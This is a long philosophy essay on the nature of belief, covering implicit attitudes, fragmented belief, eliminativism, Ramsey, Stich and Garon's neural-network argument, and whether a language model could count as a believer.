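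The test has well-known weaknesses. *Biased by our imaginings* cites a meta-analysis in which people's IAT scores correlated at only 0.24 with the attitudes they reported. The test may detect something people don't report, or it may not be very good at detecting anything. Mandelbaum (2014) admits in *Attitude, Inference, Association* that different implicit tests also agree poorly with one another. The same person's score can change a good deal from one sitting to the next. By one estimate, differences in implicit bias account for 1 to 8 per cent of the variation in how people treat other groups. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues concluded that the IAT predicts who will discriminate no better than asking people about their prejudices does. So a single score is poor evidence of what a particular person believes, but experimenters can still compare the average scores of large groups to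 find out what makes implicit attitudes change.

Most psychologists have assumed that implicit attitudes are associations. Two ideas are associated if one tends to bring the other to mind, as "salt" does "pepper". An association isn't true or false, and argument has no direct effect on it. Mandelbaum's example is someone who always thinks of beer at ten in the evening. Good advice won't stop the thought, though it may make him feel bad about having it. To break the association, he would have to experience one without the other many times, or come to associate beer with something unpleasant. Mandelbaum reasons that if arguments and evidence do change implicit attitudes, then the attitudes aren't associations. He thinks they are unconscious beliefs with the structure of sentences.

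His neatest evidence comes from an experiment that Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published in 2005. Participants saw photographs of strangers along with either good or bad information about them. They then learned whether each of these people liked or disliked a second stranger. If people merely added up associations, anyone connected with a bad person and with dislike should have seemed doubly bad. The participants' implicit attitudes followed the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend:

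| What participants learned | Prediction from adding associations | Implicit attitude to the second stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A good person likes him | Positive | Positive |
| A bad person likes him | Roughly neutral | Negative |
| A bad person dislikes him | Negative | Positive |

In another study, Pablo Briñol and colleagues gave students either strong or weak arguments for hiring black professors. One strong argument was that classes would get smaller at no extra cost, and one weak argument was that the university would look trendy. The two texts mentioned black professors equally often, but students who had read the strong arguments showed less bias on the IAT afterwards.

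Kurdi and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The case against implicit bias fatalism*, add that implicit attitudes can even follow mistakes in logic. Participants learned that if they saw a blue square, a certain person was sincere. They then saw a green circle, from which nothing follows. Some participants wrongly concluded that the person was insincere, and their implicit attitudes changed to match. The attitudes of those who reasoned correctly didn't change. In another experiment, learning that someone was a child molester immediately undid the effect of 100 mildly good deeds. (Kurdi is on the scientific advisory board of Project Implicit, whose website offers the IAT to the public, and declares this in the paper.)

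These results are strong evidence that implicit attitudes aren't just associations, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. Many of the experiments concern strangers or imaginary groups that participants had only just encountered, and attitudes toward them may work differently from attitudes absorbed over decades. Kurdi and Mandelbaum themselves want research on how to extend lasting changes from these targets to real social groups. Association and reasoning might also both contribute. Byrd (2019), in *What We Can and Can't Infer about Implicit Bias from Debiasing Experiments*, argues that if some interventions work by means other than association, this would refute both Mandelbaum's view and the associative one.

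Other papers treat implicit attitudes as something between an association and a belief. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* accepts that they take part in something like inference, but denies that they are beliefs, partly because they don't affect behaviour in the systematic way that beliefs do. *A Patchier Picture Still* puts implicit attitudes and beliefs on a single continuum, because some ordinary beliefs respond to evidence less well than some implicit attitudes do.

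If Mandelbaum is right, a person who sincerely denies that women are weak may also believe that they are. *Biased by our imaginings* notes that many people find this incoherent. It also mentions Jules Holroyd's objection that a consistent sexist, whose conscious and unconscious attitudes agree, would have the same belief twice, although philosophers usually tell beliefs apart by their content. Both objections are much weaker if people don't store all their beliefs in one place.

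### Beliefs kept apart

David Lewis explained his inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments. One fragment had the street running east–west, another had the railway running north–south, and both fragments had the street and railway running parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he used one or the other depending on the situation. When he put them together, he immediately changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

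W. V. Quine thought that all of a person's beliefs form a single web, so a change to any of them can affect the whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts this with Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory of fragments, in which someone can update a belief in one fragment without changing logically related beliefs in another. Copies of the same belief in different fragments can also have different links to other thoughts. So the consistent sexist can have the same belief in two fragments, and the egalitarian can have contradictory beliefs in different fragments.

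This theory keeps belief but gives up the claim that one state explains everything a believer says and does. Suppose Sydney's flatmate tells her that he has moved the beer to the garage. She passes this on to a guest, and ten minutes later she gets thirsty and opens the fridge. On the fragmented theory, she has updated the belief she uses in conversation but not the one she uses in the kitchen. Gendler could say that Sydney has one belief, about the garage, and a fridge-opening alief. Someone who prefers the single web could say that she forgot. It would help to know what else her old opinion does. If it also leads her to put the lemonade somewhere else because she assumes the fridge is full, it is taking part in inference, and it looks more like a belief than a habit of the arm. If she is thinking about the garage as she opens the fridge, she hasn't simply forgotten. (Fragmentation is also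 a tempting description of a language model that gives inconsistent answers to differently worded questions.)

Some of the most systematic evidence that old opinions survive alongside new ones comes from research on science education. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel examined what happens to childhood ideas, such as that the sun goes round the Earth, when people learn better. According to Scientific American, they asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements. In half of these, childhood intuition and science gave the same answer, and in the other half they gave opposite answers:

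| Statement | Intuition | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The moon revolves around the Earth. | True | True |
| The sun revolves around the moon. | False | False |
| The sun revolves around the Earth. | True | False |
| The Earth revolves around the sun. | False | True |

The students were slower and less accurate when intuition and science conflicted. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) gives figures for 65 students who did the same task. These students took 3.3 seconds on average when intuition and science agreed and 3.8 seconds when they didn't. They were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, scoring 71 per cent compared with 94 in physiology, for example, and 47 compared with 72 in evolution. They were also slower in all ten, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. In most subjects their correct answers were slower too,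 so the delay didn't come only from hesitating before wrong answers.

The researchers argue that if the scientific theory had overwritten the childhood one, nothing would be left to slow the students down. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions.

A half-second delay is weak evidence that the students hold a second belief. They scored 47 per cent on the conflicting statements about evolution, which is no better than guessing, so many of them may never have replaced the childhood theory. They may also be slow on other statements for reasons unrelated to leftover beliefs. They probably hesitate over "1/13 is greater than 1/30" because they know that 30 is greater than 13, which they have no reason to stop believing.

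Shtulman and Valcarcel also cite a finding that Yale biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. Ignorance can't explain this, but the professors might only associate being alive with moving about, without any part of them believing that plants are not alive. Some people with Alzheimer's disease provide stronger evidence that a childhood belief survives. They accept explanations that healthy people of the same age reject, such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. These patients assert the childhood view, although the disease might have caused them to form it anew.

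### Religion and delusion

In these examples, the person has two states that represent the facts differently. Neil Van Leeuwen argues that people can also hold different kinds of attitude that we call "belief". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes mundane belief from groupish belief. Mundane beliefs, such as that class is at 2 p.m., guide everyday action and tend to guide it successfully when they are true. Groupish beliefs, such as that God is a Trinity or that the Earth is flat, show that someone belongs to a group, and can do this whether or not they are true. Van Leeuwen used to call groupish belief "religious credence", which is not the same as a credence between 0 and 1.

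He and his colleagues Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann wanted to know whether ordinary people recognise such a difference. For *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), they asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences that attributed beliefs to somebody. In all five places, which differ in language and religion, people routinely used different verbs for religious beliefs and matter-of-fact ones, much as English speakers tend to say that someone "believes" in one case and "thinks" in the other. They did so even when the researchers kept the content the same and changed only the context.

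Keeping the content the same helped rule out the possibility that the choice of verb depended only on the topic. The results suggest that the distinction isn't a quirk of English or of Christianity. But they concern how people describe beliefs, and a speaker may switch verbs for many reasons. "She believes that the well is holy" might convey that the matter is controversial, or important to her, without implying that this belief works differently from her belief that the well is deep.

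A more useful way to show that there are two kinds of belief would be to compare what they do. Van Leeuwen's theory fits someone who sincerely says that prayer heals and then takes her sick child to a doctor. However, she may have only one ordinary belief, that prayer works best alongside medicine. People have also given up their money and even their lives for religious doctrines, though on his theory religious belief isn't supposed to guide everyday life. Van Leeuwen can reply that a great sacrifice is an excellent way to show that one belongs to the group. That is true, but it makes his theory harder to test, because it would then fit both people who act on a doctrine and people who don't.

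Delusions also have some of the effects of belief but not others. People with the Capgras delusion say that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as a spouse. But they may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person. If Sydney thought a stranger had taken her flatmate's place, we would expect her at least to call the police. Some philosophers conclude that delusions aren't beliefs, although the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines them as beliefs.

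A patient who doesn't act on what he says may still believe it. He may be frightened, expect that nobody will listen, or not mind the impostor's company. Some patients do act, and a few have attacked the person they took for an impostor. Before concluding that a passive patient doesn't believe what he says, we would have to know what else he believes and wants. The attempt to define belief by outward behaviour failed because of the same difficulty.

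### When there may be no yes or no

Imagine that Sydney's first landlord was called Kowalski. A year after she moves out, she can still give his name at once. After ten years she can pick it out of a list on a good day, and after twenty it only sounds vaguely familiar. There is no particular day on which she stops believing that his name was Kowalski. Schwitzgebel calls the middle of this process "in-between" believing, when it isn't quite accurate to say either that Sydney believes it or that she doesn't. He thinks the same can happen when people fail to think something through, or when their attitude varies with context and mood.

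Schwitzgebel's best-known example shows that in-between believing is different from having a credence of about 0.5. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he imagines Juliet, a white American philosopher who sincerely holds that all races are equally intelligent. She has no doubt about this and reaffirms it whenever she thinks about it. But black students never strike her as especially bright, and she is more surprised when one of them says something clever than when a white student does.

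Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Gendler's approach suggests that she believes the races are equal and alieves something else. Mandelbaum's suggests that she has two contradictory beliefs. Intellectualists hold that people like Juliet believe what they say, but Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues against giving speech this priority over other behaviour. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, Juliet's sincere judgments are only part of the pattern that matters, and her pattern is mixed. On this account, once we have described the pattern fully, there is no further fact about whether she "really" believes in equality.

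This fits his comparison of beliefs with personality traits. If a man is talkative with his friends and silent at work, nobody insists that he must be either an extrovert or an introvert. Schwitzgebel's view also explains why Juliet is a harder case than the visitor on the glass floor. The visitor departs from the normal pattern only in her feelings and hesitation on the walkway, so Schwitzgebel can agree with Gendler that she believes it is safe. Juliet departs from it every time she teaches. Gendler has to say how many automatic reactions it takes to count against what a person claims to believe, whereas Schwitzgebel expects no sharp cutoff.

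A rival explanation is that Juliet has one ordinary belief and something interferes with its effects. Salt in a plastic bag won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble. Philosophers say the bag masks the salt's disposition to dissolve. Carolina Flores and Grace Helton, who both hold that believing something requires the capacity to revise it rationally, use this idea to account for beliefs that resist evidence. Someone may ignore good evidence against her political views because giving them up would hurt her self-image. On the masking account, she still has the capacity to respond to the evidence, but her need to protect herself stops her from using it. Similarly, we could say that Juliet believes the races are equal, but habits she has picked up from a biased society mask the belief's effect on how she acts in the classroom.

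We can test such a claim by removing the mask. The frightened visitor would presumably walk across the glass if we laid a carpet over it, so it makes sense to say that the sight of the drop was masking the usual effects of her belief. If the stubborn partisan accepts the evidence as soon as it comes from someone in her own party, she evidently had the capacity to respond to it all along. But if a patient with the Capgras delusion could not give up the idea under any circumstances, it wouldn't be a belief by Helton's standard.

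In Juliet's case, it is hard to decide which part is the mask. We could equally say that she believes black students are less intelligent, and that her wish to be a decent person masks this belief when she speaks. Shtulman similarly says that scientific knowledge masks the old intuition. With salt, we know that the wrapping is the mask, because chemists can explain from salt's structure why it dissolves. With Juliet, removing the biased reactions would mean removing half of the evidence about what she believes. We might count whichever half responds to reasons as her real belief, but if Kurdi and Mandelbaum are right, implicit attitudes respond to reasons too. Siding with the half she endorses would simply be adopting intellectualism.

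Masking is even less help with the landlord. If his name comes back to Sydney one day, it may have been intact in her memory all along and just hard to retrieve. But memories can also decay. If hers has been fading for twenty years, nothing is masking it, and there is no reason to expect a yes-or-no answer to whether she believes his name was Kowalski.

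## If nothing in the brain matches the picture, do people have beliefs?

Even if there is no answer to whether Sydney still believes her landlord was called Kowalski, she could have many other beliefs. Eliminativists deny that she has any. They accept that something in her brain sends her to the fridge, but not that it is a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that they challenge the existence of mental states that even Descartes, who tried to doubt everything he could, took for granted. According to Lycan, nobody accepts eliminativism about beliefs without qualification. But Paul and Patricia Churchland, and the American philosopher Stephen Stich "in some moods", have considered it a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

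### Is everyday psychology a bad theory?

The best-known argument for eliminativism comes from Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyday psychology is a theory of what causes behaviour, and beliefs are among the things it posits.
2. This theory leaves most of mental life unexplained, has hardly improved in 2,500 years, and shows no sign of fitting in with neuroscience.
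3. A theory with such a record is probably false at its core, and the things it posits probably don't exist.
4. So there are probably no beliefs.

Like Fodor, Churchland thinks people predict one another using rough laws. For instance, someone who fears that P will usually want P to be false. He concludes that this everyday psychology, which philosophers call "folk psychology", is a theory. He adds that introspection can't prove that we have beliefs, because we describe what we find in ourselves using the theory's concepts. Our certainty doesn't prove it either, since people were once just as certain that they could see the heavens turning.

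Bogdan (2015) considers folk psychology a practice, with biological and social origins, of using and sharing information about other people. He denies that it is an early attempt at science, and he thinks it doesn't commit people to any particular design of the mind. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that the term can refer either to whatever people have in their heads that lets them predict one another or to a theory implicit in how they talk. If people predict others mainly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, there may be little theory in their heads that could be false.

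Even if folk psychology is a theory, its record may not be as bad as Churchland claims. He complains that it can't explain sleep, mental illness, visual illusions or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball. But people don't use beliefs and desires to explain most of these things, and we don't reject chemistry because it can't explain the tides. Learning is a better example for Churchland. He thinks babies have to learn to form and store propositional attitudes, so their earliest learning can't consist of storing them. Fodor would reply that babies are born with a language of thought, but that is a substantial assumption.

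Churchland also points out that the ancient Greeks explained behaviour about as well as we do. Before that, he says, people thought the wind could be angry and the moon jealous, and folk psychology has been in retreat ever since. But this retreat could equally be a sign of progress, since people stopped applying folk psychology to the wind, where it didn't work, and kept applying it to each other, where it did.

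*What Price Neurophilosophy?* argues that if folk psychology failed to reduce to neuroscience, that would not be a reason to eliminate it. Classical genetics doesn't reduce to molecular genetics, and this doesn't suggest that we should eliminate it.

Churchland anticipates this sort of defence and compares it to a defence of alchemy. Some alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemistry came along, a stubborn alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" just meant being disposed to shine, melt and so on, whatever the metal was made of. No discovery about atoms could then have refuted him. Churchland thinks functionalists protect belief from refutation in the same way.

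The story is a good warning against defining belief so loosely that nothing could count against it. But Churchland himself says that alchemists owed what success they had more to skills learned as apprentices than to their theory, and that ordinary people predict one another remarkably well. If Sydney phones a friend on Tuesday to say she will be at the station at noon on Friday, the friend can predict where her body will be then, which no neuroscientist could do from a brain scan.

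### Does science have a use for belief?

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich argued instead that "believes that P" doesn't pick out a kind of state that a science could use, even if the phrase is useful in everyday life.

Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, who was shocked as a young woman by President McKinley's assassination and often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. She would still say "McKinley was assassinated", but she could no longer say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to accept that she still believed it, or to say when she stopped. On his account, when we say that someone believes P, we mean that their state is similar to the one that would lead us to say P ourselves. How similar it has to be depends on the conversation, but a scientific classification shouldn't depend on who is talking or why.

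Stich also thought that psychologists shouldn't classify mental states by their content at all. Suppose someone made a perfect copy of Sydney this morning. The copy would move exactly as Sydney does in the same situation, but it has never met her flatmate, so its thoughts are arguably not about him. This difference in content doesn't matter for explaining how people move. Stich recalls maintaining that the cognitive psychology of the time was "really a kind of logical syntax (only psychologized)". He meant that it described how mental symbols interact without mentioning what they mean.

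According to Horgan and Woodward, who defend folk psychology, Stich thought that if a mature cognitive psychology contains no states we can identify as beliefs, then folk psychology is radically false and people don't have beliefs.

This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Weeds aren't a scientific kind either, since whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. Botanists can do without the word, but there are still weeds in Sydney's garden. To show that there are no beliefs, Stich needed to identify something that everyday talk of belief requires and the mind lacks.

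### Two small neural networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, proposed a candidate they call propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content and causal effects. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only one thing, that the car keys are in the refrigerator. That seems to make sense only if he can lose one belief and keep the rest.

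In Ramsey and colleagues' main example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying. According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology assumes that there is generally a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both.

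They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no such facts and therefore no beliefs. They don't claim that memory does work that way. Their argument applies only to networks that spread each piece of information over many connections and have no units that stand for particular things. It also applies only if such a network is a rival to other psychological theories, not just a description of how the brain carries them out.

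To illustrate the argument, they built a small network, Network A, and trained it to judge 16 sentences, ten of them true and six false. It had 16 input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Each sentence was a string of 16 ones and zeros, one for each input unit:

| Sentence | Code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 00110011 | True |
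| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | False |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 00111100 | False |

Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the results together, and adds its own bias, a fixed number. The total determines how active the unit is. The output unit does the same with the activity of the hidden units. An algorithm adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network had learned more than a list, because it correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

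Some older models of memory store each proposition at its own point in a diagram, so a researcher can delete one without changing the others. No part of Network A stores only the information that dogs have fur. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each activate eight input units, six of them shared. The first input unit is on for all 16 sentences, so its connections carry a signal for every question. If every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, and the same 73 numbers store all its information. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about fur played a part when the network answered a question about paws.

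They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". If the networks stored propositions separately, B would have an extra part for the new sentence. Instead, the weights and biases differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to fish having eggs. (This comparison is less telling than it looks, since training usually starts from random weights, and two networks trained on exactly the same sentences would normally differ all over as well.)

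Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But Ramsey and colleagues think these networks share no feature of their units and weights that a scientist could use in a law. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that helps explain what they do. If human memory worked like these networks, we wouldn't find that similarity in the brain.

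### Could the beliefs be there after all?

When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a particular pattern of activity, (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues argue that this pattern isn't the belief, because a standing belief can last for years and the network has the pattern only while it is processing the sentence. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last. But the same weights are responsible for all its dispositions, so they don't see how one could be causally active while another isn't.

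Andy Clark thought they were looking at the wrong level of description. He pointed to NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. Researchers found that the activity of its hidden units fell into groups, with vowels in one and consonants in another. They found nearly the same groups in versions that started training from different random weights. So networks can be alike in ways that comparing their weights wouldn't reveal.

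Ramsey and colleagues quote Paul Smolensky's description of connectionist networks at length. Smolensky compares the relation between these networks and older models of the mind to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues admit that this comparison is awkward for them, since the change to quantum mechanics arguably didn't eliminate the things classical physicists talked about. Egan similarly says in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday view of middle-sized objects, but also doesn't imply that there are no tables or chairs.

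These replies help explain how different networks could share a belief. They don't show that a network can use one belief without using another, because having a group for vowels doesn't give the network a separate state for each thing it has learned about vowels.

In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a counterexample, a network in which one stored item is causally active while another isn't, even though the same connections store both. Roughly, the idea is to ask what would happen if we changed the network, instead of looking for separate parts. To see how this could work, suppose an even simpler network has two inputs, with weights of 2 and 1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. A positive total means "true" and a negative one means "false". The code for "there is beer" is (1, 1), and the code for "there is milk" is (1, −1).

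| | Weights 2 and 1 | Weights 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| "There is beer" | 2 + 1 = 3, true | 0 − 1 = −1, false |
| "There is milk" | 2 − 1 = 1, true | 0 + 1 = 1, true |

Both answers depend on both weights. But if we subtract 2 from each weight, the network changes its mind about the beer and gives exactly the same answer about the milk. The sum of the weights stores the information about beer, and the difference between them stores the information about milk. When the network answers a question about beer, only the sum matters. (Researchers have since tried to edit single facts in large language models by making coordinated changes to their weights.)

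This example works because the two codes don't interfere. The codes in Network A overlap a great deal, so a change that removed one item would probably disturb others. But the example shows that a network can store things separately without storing them in separate places. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden encoding of this kind in their networks. They think their critics have to show that one exists.

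Clark also proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside a network: a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, their belief that there was a crash passes the test, but their belief that cats have fur doesn't. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau actually relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that his belief about the train wasn't a cause.

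But any test of this kind has this problem, even if it isn't about beliefs. If Sydney's stone breaks a window just before her flatmate's would have, the window would have broken without her, but we still know her stone broke it because we can trace which one hit the glass. We might similarly be able to trace Clouseau's reasoning. If his brain goes through the pattern of activity for "the train isn't running" on the way to his conclusion, and not the one for "the hotel is closed", then he used his belief about the train. The pattern is too brief to be a standing belief, but that doesn't matter as long as the standing belief produced it. Network A can't go through intermediate conclusions like this because it answers every question in a single pass, but a larger network that reasons in steps could.

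### Belief without separate parts

Dennett and Schwitzgebel can accept everything Ramsey and colleagues say about the networks, because they don't think belief requires separate inner states. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains how beliefs could be real without them. Describing a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 ones and zeros if you do it dot by dot. But if the dots form regular stripes, apart from nine that are the wrong colour, you can describe the stripes in a few words and then list the nine exceptions, using about ten binary digits for each. If the dots were all random, there would be no such shortcut. Dennett thinks a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if the shorter description isn't perfect.

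Beliefs would then be real because they help us describe and predict behaviour efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the equator. Some countries are on the equator and others aren't, even though no red stripe runs through the Congo.

This view makes it harder to say which belief or desire someone acted on. Ramsey and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. It seems possible that she went only to see her assistant, even though she would also have gone just to send the e-mails. Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are patterns can look for more of the pattern, such as what Alice was thinking about on the way and what she did first when she arrived. If that doesn't settle the question, they may have to say there is no answer. Most people would probably accept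 this about some of their own decisions, but a theory that implied it happened all the time would be much less plausible.

### Does eliminativism refute itself?

A popular objection to Churchland is that he can't state his view without contradicting it. A sentence is only noise unless it expresses what someone believes. If eliminativism is true, nobody believes anything, so "there are no beliefs" is only noise and can't be true.

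Churchland replies that this objection assumes a theory on which meaning depends on belief, which is part of what he rejects. He borrows a comparison from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones by having a vital spirit. They could have argued that anyone who denied vital spirit must be dead, and that a dead man's words mean nothing. This is a bad argument because it assumes that life depends on vital spirit, which is the claim in dispute.

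The reply works against the charge of contradiction. But biologists went on to explain life without vital spirit, while Churchland has no detailed account of meaning or evidence without belief. He speculates instead, for example, that brain states might be like complicated solids in four or five dimensions, with spoken sentences as their one-dimensional shadows. He also suggests that people might learn to connect their brains directly. He estimates that the cable between the two halves of a brain can carry at least 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People who could exchange information 400,000 times faster might well stop using sentences. These speculations make it easier to imagine a life without talk of belief, but they aren't evidence that people have no beliefs now.

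### What kind of thing is a belief?

In *The Science of Belief* (2021), Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum are much more optimistic than Stich was about a science of belief. They think researchers have already found general truths about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. In their view, people automatically accept what they hear, store their beliefs in fragments, and have a "psychological immune system" that protects the beliefs they care about most from evidence against them.

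Placebo experiments show how useful the concept of belief can be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how researchers can give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. This separates the effects of the drug from the effects of believing one is taking it. In a 2015 study by Xiaosi Gu and colleagues, the belief affected cravings and one kind of learning from rewards more than the nicotine did.

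This is a problem for anyone who says scientists have no use for belief. But it doesn't show whether the smoker's belief is a stored representation, as Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn would say, or a set of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel would.

Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. Psychologists can measure how extroverted people are and use the results to predict what they will do, even if no single brain state makes someone an extrovert. Representationalists think belief is more like an infection, whose symptoms have a common cause that scientists can find. Their best evidence would be a stored state that explained many of a believer's dispositions at once and behaved in ways we couldn't have predicted from those dispositions. Porot and Mandelbaum think they have such evidence, but some of it is disputed, including the evidence that people automatically accept what they hear.

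Both accounts could also be right about different cases. Perhaps Sydney has a stored representation that there is beer in the fridge, while her belief that people are unreliable is only a pattern in how she treats them. The Open Encyclopedia lists several other proposals to divide belief into kinds, such as separating full beliefs from credences, or religious and political beliefs from ordinary ones. Psychologists have divided memory in a similar way. They distinguish remembering how to ride a bicycle from remembering yesterday's breakfast, because brain damage can destroy one and spare the other. They still think memory exists, but they no longer expect a single theory to explain all of it.

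### How wrong can we be about belief?

If the standard picture of belief turns out to be mostly false, we have to decide whether people have beliefs that the picture describes badly, or no beliefs at all. The history of science has examples of both kinds of error. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, not that there are no planets. Early chemists thought that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned, and Lavoisier showed that there is no such substance.

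Whether people have beliefs depends partly on how words refer to things. On a simple description theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of what folk psychology says about beliefs, and if nothing does, there are no beliefs. Stich (1986), in *Leaving belief behind*, held that the word gets its ordinary meaning from its role in this everyday theory. But if a few mistakes in a theory were enough to make its terms refer to nothing, hardly any theory's terms would refer to anything, since nearly every theory contains some mistakes.

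Lycan prefers a causal theory of reference. People who used the word "water" before anyone knew that it was H₂O were still talking about H₂O. Lycan thinks the word "belief" similarly "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He expects it to be some kind of inner state that carries information, and he is willing to give up large parts of the common-sense view of it. On his view, if we found that beliefs are graded, fragmented or spread over many connections, we would have learned what beliefs are like, not that people have none.

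Ramsey and colleagues objected that this makes it too easy to conclude that something exists. By the same reasoning, we could say that phlogiston is real, that it is oxygen, and that early chemists were just wrong about many of its properties. They wanted a theory of reference somewhere between the two, but had no general rule and admitted that each case would be a judgment call.

A year later Stich decided that there was no right answer. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions about examples. He suggests imagining that the claims of a theory you accept turn out to be false, one after another, and asking at each step whether its main term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people stop having clear intuitions when the theory is seriously mistaken. So if folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, "there are no beliefs" may be neither true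 nor false. Stich admits he doesn't have the data to prove this claim about people's intuitions.

He adds that even a clear answer might not be very interesting. People's intuitions favour one way of connecting words to the world, but there are many similar ways, and on some of them "believes that P" applies to many people. If our habits of speech are the only reason to favour one over the others, it is hard to see why we should care which of them makes eliminativism true.

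Part of the dispute is still about more than words. Whether Clouseau's conclusion came from his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel is a question about Clouseau, and we could investigate it without using the word "belief". Krzysztof Poślajko suggests restating the debate for a similar reason. He accepts that people have beliefs in the ordinary sense, and asks whether believing something is a natural property, meaning one that marks a real similarity between the things that have it. We can then agree that Sydney and her flatmate both believe there is beer in the fridge, and still ask whether their minds have anything important in common because of it.

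## Which theories of belief would count a language model as a believer?

Sydney's flatmate believes that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. A current chatbot will say that it is, in English or German, even to a user who misspells "Kenya". Theories of belief differ on what the chatbot would need in order to believe this, and on how much researchers could find out by studying the model.

A chatbot combines a neural network, which only computes probabilities, with software that picks the words, keeps track of whose turn it is and may run searches or programs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask about representation mainly in the network and about action mainly in the chatbot as a whole.

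### A state that means "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya"

For a representationalist, a network believes something only if it has an internal state with that meaning, and the state functions as a belief. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main accounts and argue that language models do well on each.

On Dretske's account, a state carries the information that P if P is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Other accounts require only that the state make P more probable. Nigeria, for example, moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991. If we trained one model on texts from before the move and another on texts from after it, their states for "the capital of Nigeria" would presumably differ, and we could learn from them where the government was. An old atlas carries the same kind of information but has no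 beliefs, so carrying information is not enough for belief.

Fodor also required that the state affect behaviour. A researcher might find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, she can change the activations and watch the output. Suppose a model has processed "I ate these" and gives "apples" a high probability. If she changes what looks like its representation of the plural, and "apple" becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that representation. Researchers have had some success with such experiments, including on representations of facts.

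Fodor also required that the state take part in reasoning as a belief would. For example, the model should be able to infer from "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" that Kenya's parliament is probably in Nairobi. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the evidence is mixed. Some models that had learned "A is B" failed on "B is A", and one small network that played the board game Othello seemed to choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

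On structural accounts, internal states represent things only if the relations between the states mirror the relations between the things. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the early language model GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. After examples from only the north and east, the model could also answer for the south and west. A network can also represent a relation as a step from one list of numbers to another. The step from France to Paris, for example, is similar to the step from Japan to Tokyo. With invented numbers, if France is (4, 1) and Paris is (5, 3), the step is (1, 2). The same step from Kenya at (2, 6) leads to (3, 8), where we would expect to find Nairobi. But structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because a street plan and a plumbing diagram could have the same structure.

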